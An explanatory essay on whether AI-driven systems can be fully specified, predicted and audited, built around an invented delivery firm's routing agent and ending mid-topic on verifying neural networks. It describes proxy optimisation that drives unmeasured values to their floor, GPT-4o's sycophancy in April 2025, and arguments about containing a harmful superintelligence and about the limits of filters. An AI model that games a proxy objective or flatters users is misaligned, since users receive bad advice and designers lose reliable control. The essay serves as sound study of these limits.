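# Whether complex AI-driven systems can be fully specified, audited and predicted by their designers

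## What it means to specify, predict and audit a system

Designers specify a system by writing down what it must and must not do, and they predict it by stating in advance what it will do. In an audit, someone independent of the builder checks claims about the system against evidence. Aircraft makers and banks did versions of all three long before artificial intelligence (AI). The tasks are harder for large systems that include AI, because designers do not write the central component's behaviour line by line and often deploy it in settings they do not control, such as markets. Researchers in AI safety and governance therefore ask how far designers can get with each task and whether anyone could ever complete it.

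An invented delivery firm will serve as the example. Each morning it has about two thousand parcels to deliver, and it employs no drivers. Its routing agent, an AI system, reads the orders, groups them into routes and offers each route at a price on an open market, where independent drivers accept or refuse. Other delivery firms, a supermarket and several pharmacies hire from the same pool of drivers, and some of these businesses use their own agents. The firm has three rules: chilled medicines must arrive within four hours of collection, no driver may drive for more than nine hours a day, and no route may cost more than £80.

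### Training and agents

The core of the routing agent is a neural network, a large mathematical function that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine the output the network gives for each input.

Suppose the firm's engineers begin with a small network that estimates how long a route will take. Its weights start as random numbers. The engineers feed in a past route, and the network estimates 40 minutes when the driver took 55. A training algorithm then calculates, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have brought the estimate closer to 55, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. This repeats for perhaps a million routes, until the errors stop shrinking. The engineers never enter a rule that rain slows traffic, but if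 rain helps to explain the journey times in the data, the weights will probably come to reflect it.

Developers of language models, the kind of network inside most current agents, apply the same procedure to text. The network predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the algorithm corrects the weights when the prediction is wrong. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, the developers adapt the network to its intended use. They supply examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which desirable outputs receive a numerical reward and undesirable ones a penalty.

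The designers choose the data, the size and layout of the network, and the objective, which is the quantity that training pushes up or down. The objective is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. For example, the firm can count punctual parcels per pound spent, but it has no direct count of good service. The designers do not choose the value of each weight, or the behaviour that results from all the weights together. In a conventional program, an engineer who finds that medicines arrive late can look for the line that ranks the orders and rewrite it, but a trained network has no such line. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a research summary from the company that makes the Claude models, states that humans do not program these models directly, and that the strategies the models acquire in training are inscrutable to their own developers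 when they first appear.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, covers systems that work with little human oversight, break a broad goal into smaller ones, and use tools to act on their surroundings rather than only converse. In the routing agent, the model reads its instructions and the order list, then produces a request, such as one for the travel time between two districts. Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, passes the request to a map service and adds the reply to the model's input. This repeats, with a new request each time, until every route has a driver. Some steps only gather information, while others change the situation the agent faces next. Once a driver has accepted a route, for example, that driver is no longer available, and a rival firm's agent may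 already have raised its prices.

### How the tasks come apart

A specification states what a system must and must not do, precisely enough that someone can check the system's behaviour against it. The four-hour rule for medicines meets this standard, but "Deliver promptly" is too vague. The most exacting kind is a precise mathematical statement, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) calls a formal specification.

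*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two questions that arise once a specification exists: validation ("did I build the right system?") and verification ("did I build the system right?"). The firm's system could follow every rule and still fail validation because the firm forgot to forbid leaving medicines on a doorstep in July. Definitions of verification vary. The Singapore glossary includes any justification, qualitative or quantitative, that a system meets its specification, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for confirming that any specific claim is true. In a stricter sense, verification is a proof, under stated assumptions, that a system meets its specification. The stricter sense is more useful for asking what can be proved, because a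 hundred good days give the firm some confidence in its agent but don't prove that it will work correctly the next day.

Specifying a system's behaviour does not ensure that the system will behave that way. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a detailed description of the values and behaviour the company intends the model to have, and conceded that the model's outputs might not always adhere to it.

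To predict is to say in advance what a system will do or what will follow, without judging what ought to happen. Some predictions name particular events, such as that a certain driver will take route 14 at £62. Others give only the general kind of outcome, such as that prices will rise when it rains. The economist Friedrich Hayek called these pattern predictions. A firm that can make only pattern predictions may still be able to plan its budget.

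An audit is an evidence-based check of claims about a system by someone independent of its builder. In *Auditing large language models* (2023), the subject can be an AI system, an organisation, a process or some combination of them. *AI auditing* (2024) requires only that the assessor be operationally distinct from the team that engineered the system, so a separate department of the same firm could qualify. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, class such work as an internal audit and note that outsiders tend not to regard it as credible. They also distinguish auditability from explainability. For example, an auditor can count late parcels without knowing why the model ranked them as it did.

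Specification, prediction and auditing can each succeed where the other two fail. The nine-hour rule, for example, is well specified, because anyone with the right records can tell whether a driver complied on a given day. Yet nobody at the firm can predict how long a particular driver will spend at the wheel next Tuesday. An auditor may be unable to establish it even afterwards if the driver also works for two competitors that don't share their records.

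A system can also be predictable without being specified or auditable. A dispatcher who has watched the agent for a year may always be right in predicting that it will leave the outlying villages until last on wet Fridays. But the firm has never specified how late the agent may reach a village, and if it deletes its routing data every night, an auditor has nothing to examine.

For the remaining case, suppose the firm claims that throughout March it paid drivers exactly what it had offered them. An auditor with the offers and bank statements can confirm this to the penny, even though nobody predicted the March prices or wrote down how the agent should set them. An audit still needs something to check against, which *AI auditing* calls "articulated expectations", so every audit involves a small amount of specification, but it does not require a specification of the whole system.

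### Model, engineered system and population

A claim about "the system" can refer to a single model, an engineered system or a whole market. A model is one trained network. An engineered system combines one or more models with their tools, their permissions and the monitors that watch them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The delivery firm's engineered system includes the map service, a payment account and a filter that blocks any offer above £80. The market is made up of people and many separately owned systems. Its prices emerge without anyone planning them, so they are what Hayek called a spontaneous order, in contrast to the designed order of the firm's own software.

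A rule can fail at one level and hold at another. If the model proposes £95 for a route across the river, it breaches the price rule, but the engineered system still keeps the rule because the filter stops the offer before any driver sees it. The nine-hour limit can hold within each firm but fail across them, since three firms may each keep a driver under nine hours on their own routes while the driver spends fourteen hours at the wheel in total. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an assessor examines one component in isolation and treats the result as enough to judge the whole.

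The borders between the levels are partly a matter of choice. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single agent's workflow may combine a model, scaffolding, outside tools and later services that different parties maintain, so even the firm's own system contains parts that belong to others. It still counts as an engineered system because one organisation decides how the parts fit together. In the market, nobody has that power over all the participants. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the earlier edition of the Singapore document, makes a similar point about content filters, which one analyst may count as part of the system and another as a control around it. Anyone who claims to have specified or audited a system should therefore state what they count as part of it.

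### What "cannot" and "fully" mean

The statement that designers cannot specify, predict or audit a system has three senses.

The strongest claim is that the task is impossible in principle, however much time and money people spend on it. For example, if too few drivers turn up one morning, no agent can deliver every parcel that day and also keep every driver under nine hours, however well it is engineered. An audit can be impossible in the same way. If two different histories would have left exactly the same records, no auditor can tell from the records alone which one took place.

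A task may instead be possible in principle but take too much time or money. Suppose the firm wants to test its agent on every sequence in which twenty orders could arrive, in case the sequence affects the routes. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 such sequences, about 2.4 × 10^18, so at a million trials a second the test would take some 77,000 years. It is still logically possible because the number is finite, and a cleverer method might settle the matter without trying each case. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to cost more as they provide more assurance, although automation may lower some of the costs but not others. They describe four levels of assurance and judge the highest two not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Those two levels seem impractical for now rather than impossible, because they need further research and preparation, and nobody has shown that this work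 could never succeed.

In the remaining sense, the task is not permitted. An auditor could perhaps read the agent's instructions in an afternoon, but the firm's contract with the model's developer may give no right to see them. The market's operator may keep bids confidential, and privacy law may stop the firm from handing over drivers' movements. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers that share non-public information with outsiders typically do so under individually negotiated contracts. How much an auditor can learn depends partly on whether the contract covers the model's internals or only its outputs. Jenkins and colleagues add that another party may control the logs that a human supervisor needs.

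These senses call for different responses. A new contract clause can remove a prohibition immediately, but two contradictory rules will still conflict however large the budget is. A company that could open its records but chooses not to therefore can't use a proof of impossibility as an excuse.

The word "fully" raises the standard for each task. A full specification would settle what the agent must do with every input, including an address in two alphabets and a driver's message meant to trick it into paying twice. A full prediction would cover every future state of the agent and its surroundings, including those after the developer has replaced the model and a new competitor has entered the market. A full audit would trace every consequence of the agent's actions, including a pharmacy's failure to find a driver because the firm had just hired the last one.

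Engineers often mean something more modest by completeness. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the aim in avionics as a specification that is correct and complete with respect to the intended behaviour. The firm could write such a specification for its payment limit and still not know how its agent will affect prices across the city. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* observes that if a system keeps learning in use, a proof about it has to allow for later changes in the system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may also become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid.

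People can disagree about whether complete knowledge of a system, in this demanding sense, is attainable. Whether partial knowledge is enough for safe use is a separate question, and evidence about one may not bear on the other. A single input whose handling nobody could possibly foresee would refute the claim to complete knowledge. It would not settle whether the firm may run its agent, because that depends on what remains unknown and how much harm could result, so two engineers who agree that complete knowledge is unattainable may still disagree about running the agent.

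If the firm's bank refuses all payments beyond £100,000 per calendar day, the firm knows the most its agent can spend in that time without having to predict any offer. That limit may be enough for the finance director, but it gives no assurance to a patient whose insulin is in a hot van.

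## Why a complete specification is hard to write

The delivery firm could deal with the hot van by adding a fourth rule that medicines must stay between 2 and 8 degrees. Drivers might then keep their vans cold by leaving engines running outside a school, and the firm might add a fifth rule. After each addition, the firm still can't tell how many rules are missing. Economists studied this problem in contracts between people before AI researchers took it up.

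### Incomplete contracts

A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. Almost no real contract does this. Suppose a firm hires a driver for a year. If neither side imagines that a bridge might close, the contract will have no clause about it. Other matters are easy to foresee but hard to enforce. Both sides may agree that the driver should be polite to customers, and both may know when he hasn't been, but neither could prove it to a judge. Some terms would be enforceable but aren't worth writing. Clauses for every combination of roadworks, illness and snow would cost more in lawyers' fees than they saved in disputes.

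Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, find similar causes in AI: designers make mistakes, some of what they value is hard to measure, and engineering is expensive. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the reward a designer specifies for an AI system to an incomplete contract, whose gaps they regard as unavoidable. They conclude that people cannot be sure what an AI agent is optimising, even when it is plainly optimising something.

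Contracts between people work fairly well despite their gaps because the parties can rely on a great deal outside the document. A court can apply a duty of reasonable care that nobody wrote down. Most disagreements never reach court, because the driver already knows what customers and colleagues consider decent work. If the bridge is closed, he will call the office or take the next bridge, and it won't occur to him to drive along the towpath. According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested that research in law and economics could therefore help with misspecified AI.

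An AI system doesn't automatically have this support. A network trained only on journey times and prices has learned nothing about decent work. A language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing may supply many of the missing terms, but its designers can't assume they will be the ones a court would supply. The designers also have to decide when an agent should fill a gap in its instructions and when it should defer to a person, which Hadfield and Koh treat as a design choice. A routing agent that phoned the office about every closed road would be of little use, but if it never phoned, it would sometimes guess badly.

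### When a proxy leaves something out

A gap in the specification matters more the harder the system optimises for the parts that its designers did write down. The firm's objective, punctual parcels per pound spent, is a proxy for good service. It may be quite a good one as long as nobody is trying to raise it, since a well-run morning tends to produce both punctual parcels and contented customers. But according to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people turn it into a target. An agent that works to raise the firm's figure may find ways that don't help customers, such as turning away parcels that are likely to be late.

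Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a result about one form of this problem. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so they can't all be raised indefinitely, and each has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps raising it as far as the resources allow.

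If this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This would increase the machine's score, so the state would not be final.

Ending at the floor need not be a disaster, because some floors are tolerable. The main theorem identifies when the person's utility, the total value they place on the state of the world, will fall below any level one cares to name. It has two conditions:

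- Moving far enough in any direction must make the world either unattainable or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level *u*, the set of attainable states with utility of at least *u* must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Diminishing returns can produce this, because each further gain in one attribute is then worth less, or costs more of the others.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy must have a sufficiently low floor.

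When both conditions hold, the optimisation method does not affect the person's final outcome. The choice of proxy does not affect it either, as long as the proxy increases with every attribute it includes and leaves out at least one.

For example, suppose the firm's staff have twelve hours each morning to divide among planning punctual routes (*a* hours), finding cheaper drivers (*b* hours) and checking that medicines stay cold (*c* hours). The morning's value to the firm is ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the time spent on any task adds about 0.69, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The best division is four hours each, which gives a value of 3 × ln 4, or about 4.16.

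The firm lets its agent divide the hours, but the proxy is only ln *a* + ln *b*, because nobody thought to include temperature. The temperature checks always get at least 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds. If the agent starts with eight hours on those checks and gradually moves the time elsewhere, the figures change as follows.

| Hours on temperature (*c*) | Hours on each other task (*a* and *b*) | Proxy | True value |
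|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 0.1 | 5.95 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 0.01 | 5.995 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

The proxy improves at every step, and at first the true value does too, so a manager who compared the two early on would have found the proxy trustworthy. In the last step, the agent takes about five minutes from the temperature checks and gains less than 0.02 on the proxy, while the firm loses 2.29.

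The size of the loss depends largely on the floor, the minimum time that the checks are guaranteed. If the checks always received a full hour, the agent would stop at a true value of 3.41, which isn't far below the best. With a floor of 0.0001 hours, the value would fall to −5.63. A floor is therefore a strong safeguard, but the firm can only write one for a task it has thought of.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a similar curve from a model of a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Overall value rises, levels off and then drops. The designers are eventually worse off than when they began, whichever two attributes they choose.

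The *Meta Review* (2020) from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference to which the paper was submitted, reports that reviewers had some doubts about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. The theorem concerns a machine that optimises a fixed proxy indefinitely, whereas a real agent may stop after a few hours, and a firm can change the objective if the results are bad. So the theorem does not imply that every incomplete objective leads to disaster in practice, but it gives designers more reason to worry as optimisation becomes stronger and people intervene less.

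One of the paper's remedies is to have the machine leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. In the model, any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but in practice the machine would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed.

Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. This can't help if the agent might waste resources without limit, because the only safe course is then to switch it off at once. But if the agent wastes nothing, a proxy built from the attributes that currently matter most will improve the person's situation for a while. In the example, when the hours stand at two, two and eight, an extra hour is worth most on punctuality and cost. The incomplete proxy therefore helps until each task has four hours, when the firm must replace it or stop the agent. The remedy works only if the firm can react before the agent has moved too far.

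### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a milder problem of this kind with an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and described it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that reflect, for example, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data.

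Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably made matters worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test against the old model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests required for release specifically measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model based on the users' response.

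The release was complete on 25 April. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report, describes fawning replies even where the context didn't call for agreement. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the pursuit of human approval, sometimes by exploiting evaluators' quirks to make answers look better without improving them.

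By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block future releases over problems of behaviour or personality, even when A/B results looked good, and give more weight to testers' impressions.

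In this case, OpenAI's written specification already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the reward signals did not enforce this well enough and the tests did not check for it. In its first statement, copied in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user feels about an answer at the time, which may reveal little about whether the advice proves good over the next month.

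OpenAI's account supports the case for changing a proxy quickly. Users received the flattering model for only a few days, partly because OpenAI kept monitoring it after it had passed its tests. The account doesn't establish that the conditions of the proxy theorem held, and OpenAI reversed the update long before honesty fell anywhere near its minimum.

### Principles written for a model to interpret

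OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that discouraged sycophancy, is a public description of how the company's models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude serves a similar purpose. Both companies write these documents in ordinary language and rely on the model to work out what the text requires in situations they did not foresee. A capable model may then fill in some of what the text leaves out, as the court and the considerate driver do for an incomplete contract.

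OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) begins with the company's goals, such as making models useful and preventing serious harm. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that these goals help to resolve ambiguities, but that the model should not pursue them independently. It should instead follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions by their source. A few hard rules bind everyone, including a rule against helping to build a bomb. Users or the businesses building on the model can change the defaults that rank below these rules. For example, the model shouldn't normally insult people, but it may if a user asks for a comic roast.

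The document lists considerations to weigh in cases that no rule settles, and it gives worked examples. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

Written principles can cover more situations than exact rules, but they are harder to check. The Model Spec's guidance on side effects, unlike the nine-hour limit, requires judgement. A model should avoid irreversible actions and act in proportion to its objective, while also completing the task quickly. Suppose the routing agent cancels one driver's route to free a van for an urgent insulin delivery. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether that was proportionate, and each could cite the guidance for their view.

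OpenAI aims for rules clear enough that one reader can write an answer and another can tell whether it complies, with some judgement calls in borderline cases. Such rules are too loose for a formal proof but clear enough to test against. In March 2026 the company released a set of test scenarios that uses a few examples to cover as many of the document's statements as possible. OpenAI reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Part of the improvement comes from judging older models against newer policies. The percentages also apply only to the chosen scenarios, so they don't imply that GPT-5.4 Thinking breaks the rules in 13% of real conversations.

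Better drafting alone would not close this gap. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the document. Training can lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently when circumstances change. Because the document is revised, anyone checking compliance also needs to know which edition applied at the time. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party tracker, lists an update dated 29 October 2026, with clearer guidance on subjects including human intent, oversight and memory.

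In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the more basic argument that plain text has no structure for separating values from other things people write down, such as political slogans, or for reasoning reliably about new cases. Developers then have to keep patching vague principles after they fail. One example is an AI moderator that bans members of minorities for reclaiming slurs once used against them. Edelman, Tan and colleagues propose representations that make explicit what counts as a value and how it supports other values, but they acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

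OpenAI does not claim that it can write down everything that matters. It compares the Model Spec to a national constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs later rulings to fill the gaps. The comparison is apt, but it also exposes a weakness, because a court that interprets a contract is independent of both parties, while OpenAI drafts the Model Spec, approves changes to it and trains the models that are supposed to follow it.

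### Disagreement about values

Unforeseen events and poor proxies are problems even for designers who know exactly what they want. Often the people affected by a system also want different things. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) distinguish normative uncertainty from normative indeterminacy. Under uncertainty, an answer exists but the system has yet to learn it. For example, the firm may not know how long a pharmacy is willing to wait for a delivery, but it can collect data or ask. Under indeterminacy, the people concerned have no agreed standard for anyone to learn.

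Suppose villagers think the firm should give every address the same service, while customers in town want it to deliver as many parcels as possible by noon. A bigger survey would measure the split more accurately, but it wouldn't settle which rule the firm should adopt. The firm could write either rule precisely, and an engineer might verify that the agent follows it, but the two groups would still disagree about whether the firm had built the right system.

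Dobbe and colleagues object that much research on value alignment assumes a precise description of human preferences already exists or that a machine could discover one. They argue that mathematics alone cannot remove vagueness about what counts as safe, and that developers need to deliberate with the people affected. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which the options matter a great deal and differ greatly in kind, yet neither is better than the other. Someone then has to decide, and the people involved may have unequal power over the decision.

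How designers record values can make such disagreements harder to work through. A ranking of preferences may show that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, but, as Edelman and colleagues point out, it leaves out their reasons. The first group may care about democratic debate, and the second about the safety of people whom abuse would silence. If each group knows the other's reasons, they may find a compromise.

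OpenAI reports that its staff often reach consensus on the Model Spec, especially when they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. But they all work for one company, while ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could capture every preference across so many cultures. Users can change many of the defaults but not the hard rules, which OpenAI sets after inviting public comment.

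## What can be proved about a system's behaviour

Suppose the delivery firm has settled on a rule that everyone accepts and a computer can check, such as the £80 limit on each route. Before the agent starts work, the firm wants to know that no order list could lead it to offer more. That would take a proof, because the firm can't test every list. Mathematicians have known since the middle of the last century that no single method can supply such proofs for all programs. A proof may well exist for a particular program, and the usual obstacle is the work needed to find it.

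### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find a single method that can determine, in finite time, whether any given program will finish or run forever on any given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. If such a checker existed, an engineer could use it to build a second program that reads the text of any program and checks whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. The second program would then loop forever if the answer was yes and stop if the answer was no. Given its own text, the second program would do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong about at least this program.

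Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, such as whether it ever offers a driver more than £80, rather than what its text contains, such as the number 80. It states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

The proof is a reduction, which means it shows that anyone who could solve the new problem could also solve the halting problem. For the price limit, it runs as follows:

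1. Assume that a price checker exists. Given the text of any program, it always determines correctly whether the program would ever offer a driver more than £80.
2. Choose any program *A* and any input *i*.
3. Write a new program, *T*, which first runs *A* on *i* in isolation, so that nothing *A* does can reach a driver. If *A* finishes, *T* then offers a driver £95.
4. *T* therefore makes an offer above £80 if *A* halts on *i*, and makes no offer at all if *A* runs forever.
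5. Give the text of *T* to the price checker, without running *T*. The result reveals whether *A* halts on *i*.

Since *A* and *i* could be anything, the price checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no price checker works for every program.

The same construction works for every other behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. If an idle program, which runs forever and does nothing, lacks the property, *T* runs *A* on *i* and then behaves exactly like some program *B* that has it. *T* then has the property only if *A* halts. If the idle program has the property, *B* is instead a program that lacks it, and *T* lacks the property only if *A* halts.

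### The argument about superintelligent AI

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a hypothetical AI that far surpasses the best human minds. In its thought experiment, a control program examines the AI's program, *R*, and its input, *D*, which describes the state of the world. The control program must block the run if it would harm people and allow it otherwise, so it needs a function, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always gives the right answer.

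The proof that no such function exists uses a program called HaltHarm. It runs any chosen Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, on any chosen input, and then carries out a procedure that harms people. HaltHarm does harm only if the chosen machine halts, so a correct Harm function would solve the halting problem.

This proves only that no function can classify every program. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that such a machine must be able to run any program and that its language includes at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that containment is incomputable, and that the best anyone could hope for in practice is a checker with a small but positive error rate.

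This definition of containment is demanding because the control program must allow every harmless run as well as block every harmful one. The theorem no longer applies if the control program may also block any run it can't show to be harmless. In the extreme case it could block everything, which would stop every harmful program but be useless. Programmers already use tools between these extremes. Many programming languages have a type checker, which rejects any program it can't show to be free of certain errors, including some programs that would have run well. A firm may accept losing a few harmless programs in exchange for that assurance.

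Alfonseca and colleagues consider proving properties of restricted classes of programs, as engineers have done for train scheduling, but doubt that this could help with superintelligence. A machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty would need a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, and they believe that the available techniques could not handle such a machine.

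### Proofs about particular programs

The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that a program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is entirely predictable, despite Rice's theorem about programs in general. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also rejects the assumption about running any program. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but people have reasons for the ones they choose, and engineers could design an AI that never runs arbitrary subroutines.

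Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers, very small Turing machines that do as much as possible before they halt, but work on these machines has since supported this reply. The record holder among machines with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (The bbchallenge Collaboration, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof that no five-state machine that starts with a blank tape and eventually halts runs for longer than the record holder. The proof is written in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The general problem is still undecidable, and the five-state case required a large group of contributors and several different methods, some devised for a single machine.

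*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the impossibility result concerns arbitrary programs, which designers don't have to judge if they build their own systems from proven parts. They can start with a few components that they have proved to behave correctly, and combine them only by operations that they have proved to preserve this. They can build infinitely many systems in this way, each with a proof that it behaves correctly.

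The halting problem doesn't arise for many neural networks. A network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple steps, so it always finishes. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs. The question is decidable because someone could in principle run the network on each input and check the output, but for most networks this would be as impractical as testing every sequence in which the firm's orders could arrive.

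The same reasoning applies to every real computer, since none has unlimited memory. Melo and colleagues reply that a machine with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, too many for its finiteness to help in practice. They want designers to impose a much tighter limit of around 2^80 states. Even 2^80 states would take a million computers about 38 years to check, with each computer checking a billion states a second.

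An easier approach is to filter the outputs. The designers write a judge, a function that accepts or rejects each output, and the system replaces every rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. The delivery firm's £80 filter works like this. The guarantee holds whatever the network produces, so nobody has to analyse its weights. But Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. Checking a price limit takes one comparison, but nobody has a function that recognises every harmful output.

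Agents make the guarantee harder to keep, because an agent's scaffolding calls the model repeatedly, and the loop may never end even if every call finishes. The simplest remedy is a counter in the scaffolding that stops the agent after, for example, 500 calls. The judge must also look at more than one output at a time. If the routing agent offers a driver five routes of two hours each, each route is within the nine-hour limit, but a driver who accepts all five will work ten hours.

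Melo and colleagues also suggest giving an AI an objective in which the penalty for elapsed time eventually exceeds any possible reward, so that stopping becomes the best choice. This would work only if the AI maximised that objective, which training does not ensure. A counter in ordinary software is more reliable because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. With either method, a system that is guaranteed to halt may still be unsafe, though a computer could, in principle, determine whether it is.

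### Complexity and certificates

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that safety verification has a limit that would remain even with unlimited computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since the program has to contain the whole record.

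In Hasan's model, each string *x* encodes one case: an input, the system's output and the policy the output should satisfy. For the delivery firm, a case might consist of one morning's orders, one offer and the price rule. The verifier is a fixed formal theory, a set of axioms and rules of proof. Hasan assumes that the theory is sound (it proves only true statements), that a program can list all its proofs, and that the theory can express statements about both compliance and complexity.

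He also assumes that compliant cases are plentiful. For infinitely many lengths *m*, at least 2^(*m*−*d*) of the 2^*m* possible strings must comply, where *d* is a constant. If *d* is 3, at least one string in eight complies. Fewer than 2^(*m*−*d*) programs are shorter than *m*−*d* bits, which is too few to print all the compliant strings. Some compliant cases must therefore have a complexity of at least *m*−*d*, which grows without limit as *m* does.

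The theorem states that, once *n* is large enough, the theory can't prove any statement of the form "*x* complies and *K*(*x*) is greater than *n*". Suppose it could prove such a statement when *n* is a billion. A program could then go through the theory's proofs in order until it found one of such a statement, and print the *x* in it. This program might be a hundred thousand bits long, because it needs only the axioms, a search procedure and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits to write. Yet according to the proof, no program of a billion bits or fewer can print that *x*. The proved statement would therefore be false, and a sound theory can't prove a false statement.

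Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity, but this does not follow. The theorem shows that the theory can't prove that a case is both compliant and highly complex, but the firm only needs to know that it is compliant. Suppose the morning's orders are a billion random bits and the offer is £62. Comparing 62 with 80 proves that the offer complies, however complex the orders are. More generally, if a program can check a rule in finite time, even a modest formal theory can certify every compliant case, because the steps of the check serve as the proof. Some rules, such as a rule that a program must never halt, do have compliant cases that a given theory can't certify, but that follows from Turing's result and not from the complexity of the cases.

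Hasan takes the theorem as a reason to rely on certificates. A designer would require the system to supply a proof with each output, so the verifier would only have to check that proof, not recognise all acceptable behaviour. This can't overcome limits on what is provable, since a true statement with no proof in the theory has no certificate in it either. It helps in practice because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. For example, an agent that plans routes for 200 drivers and must keep each under nine hours could attach a timetable for each driver, and a short program could add up the hours without replanning the routes.

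### Checking a neural network by cases

Most work on verifying neural networks concerns a single trained network and a precise statement about its outputs. The verifier searches a permitted range of inputs for one that produces a forbidden output. It either finds such a counterexample or proves that none exists.

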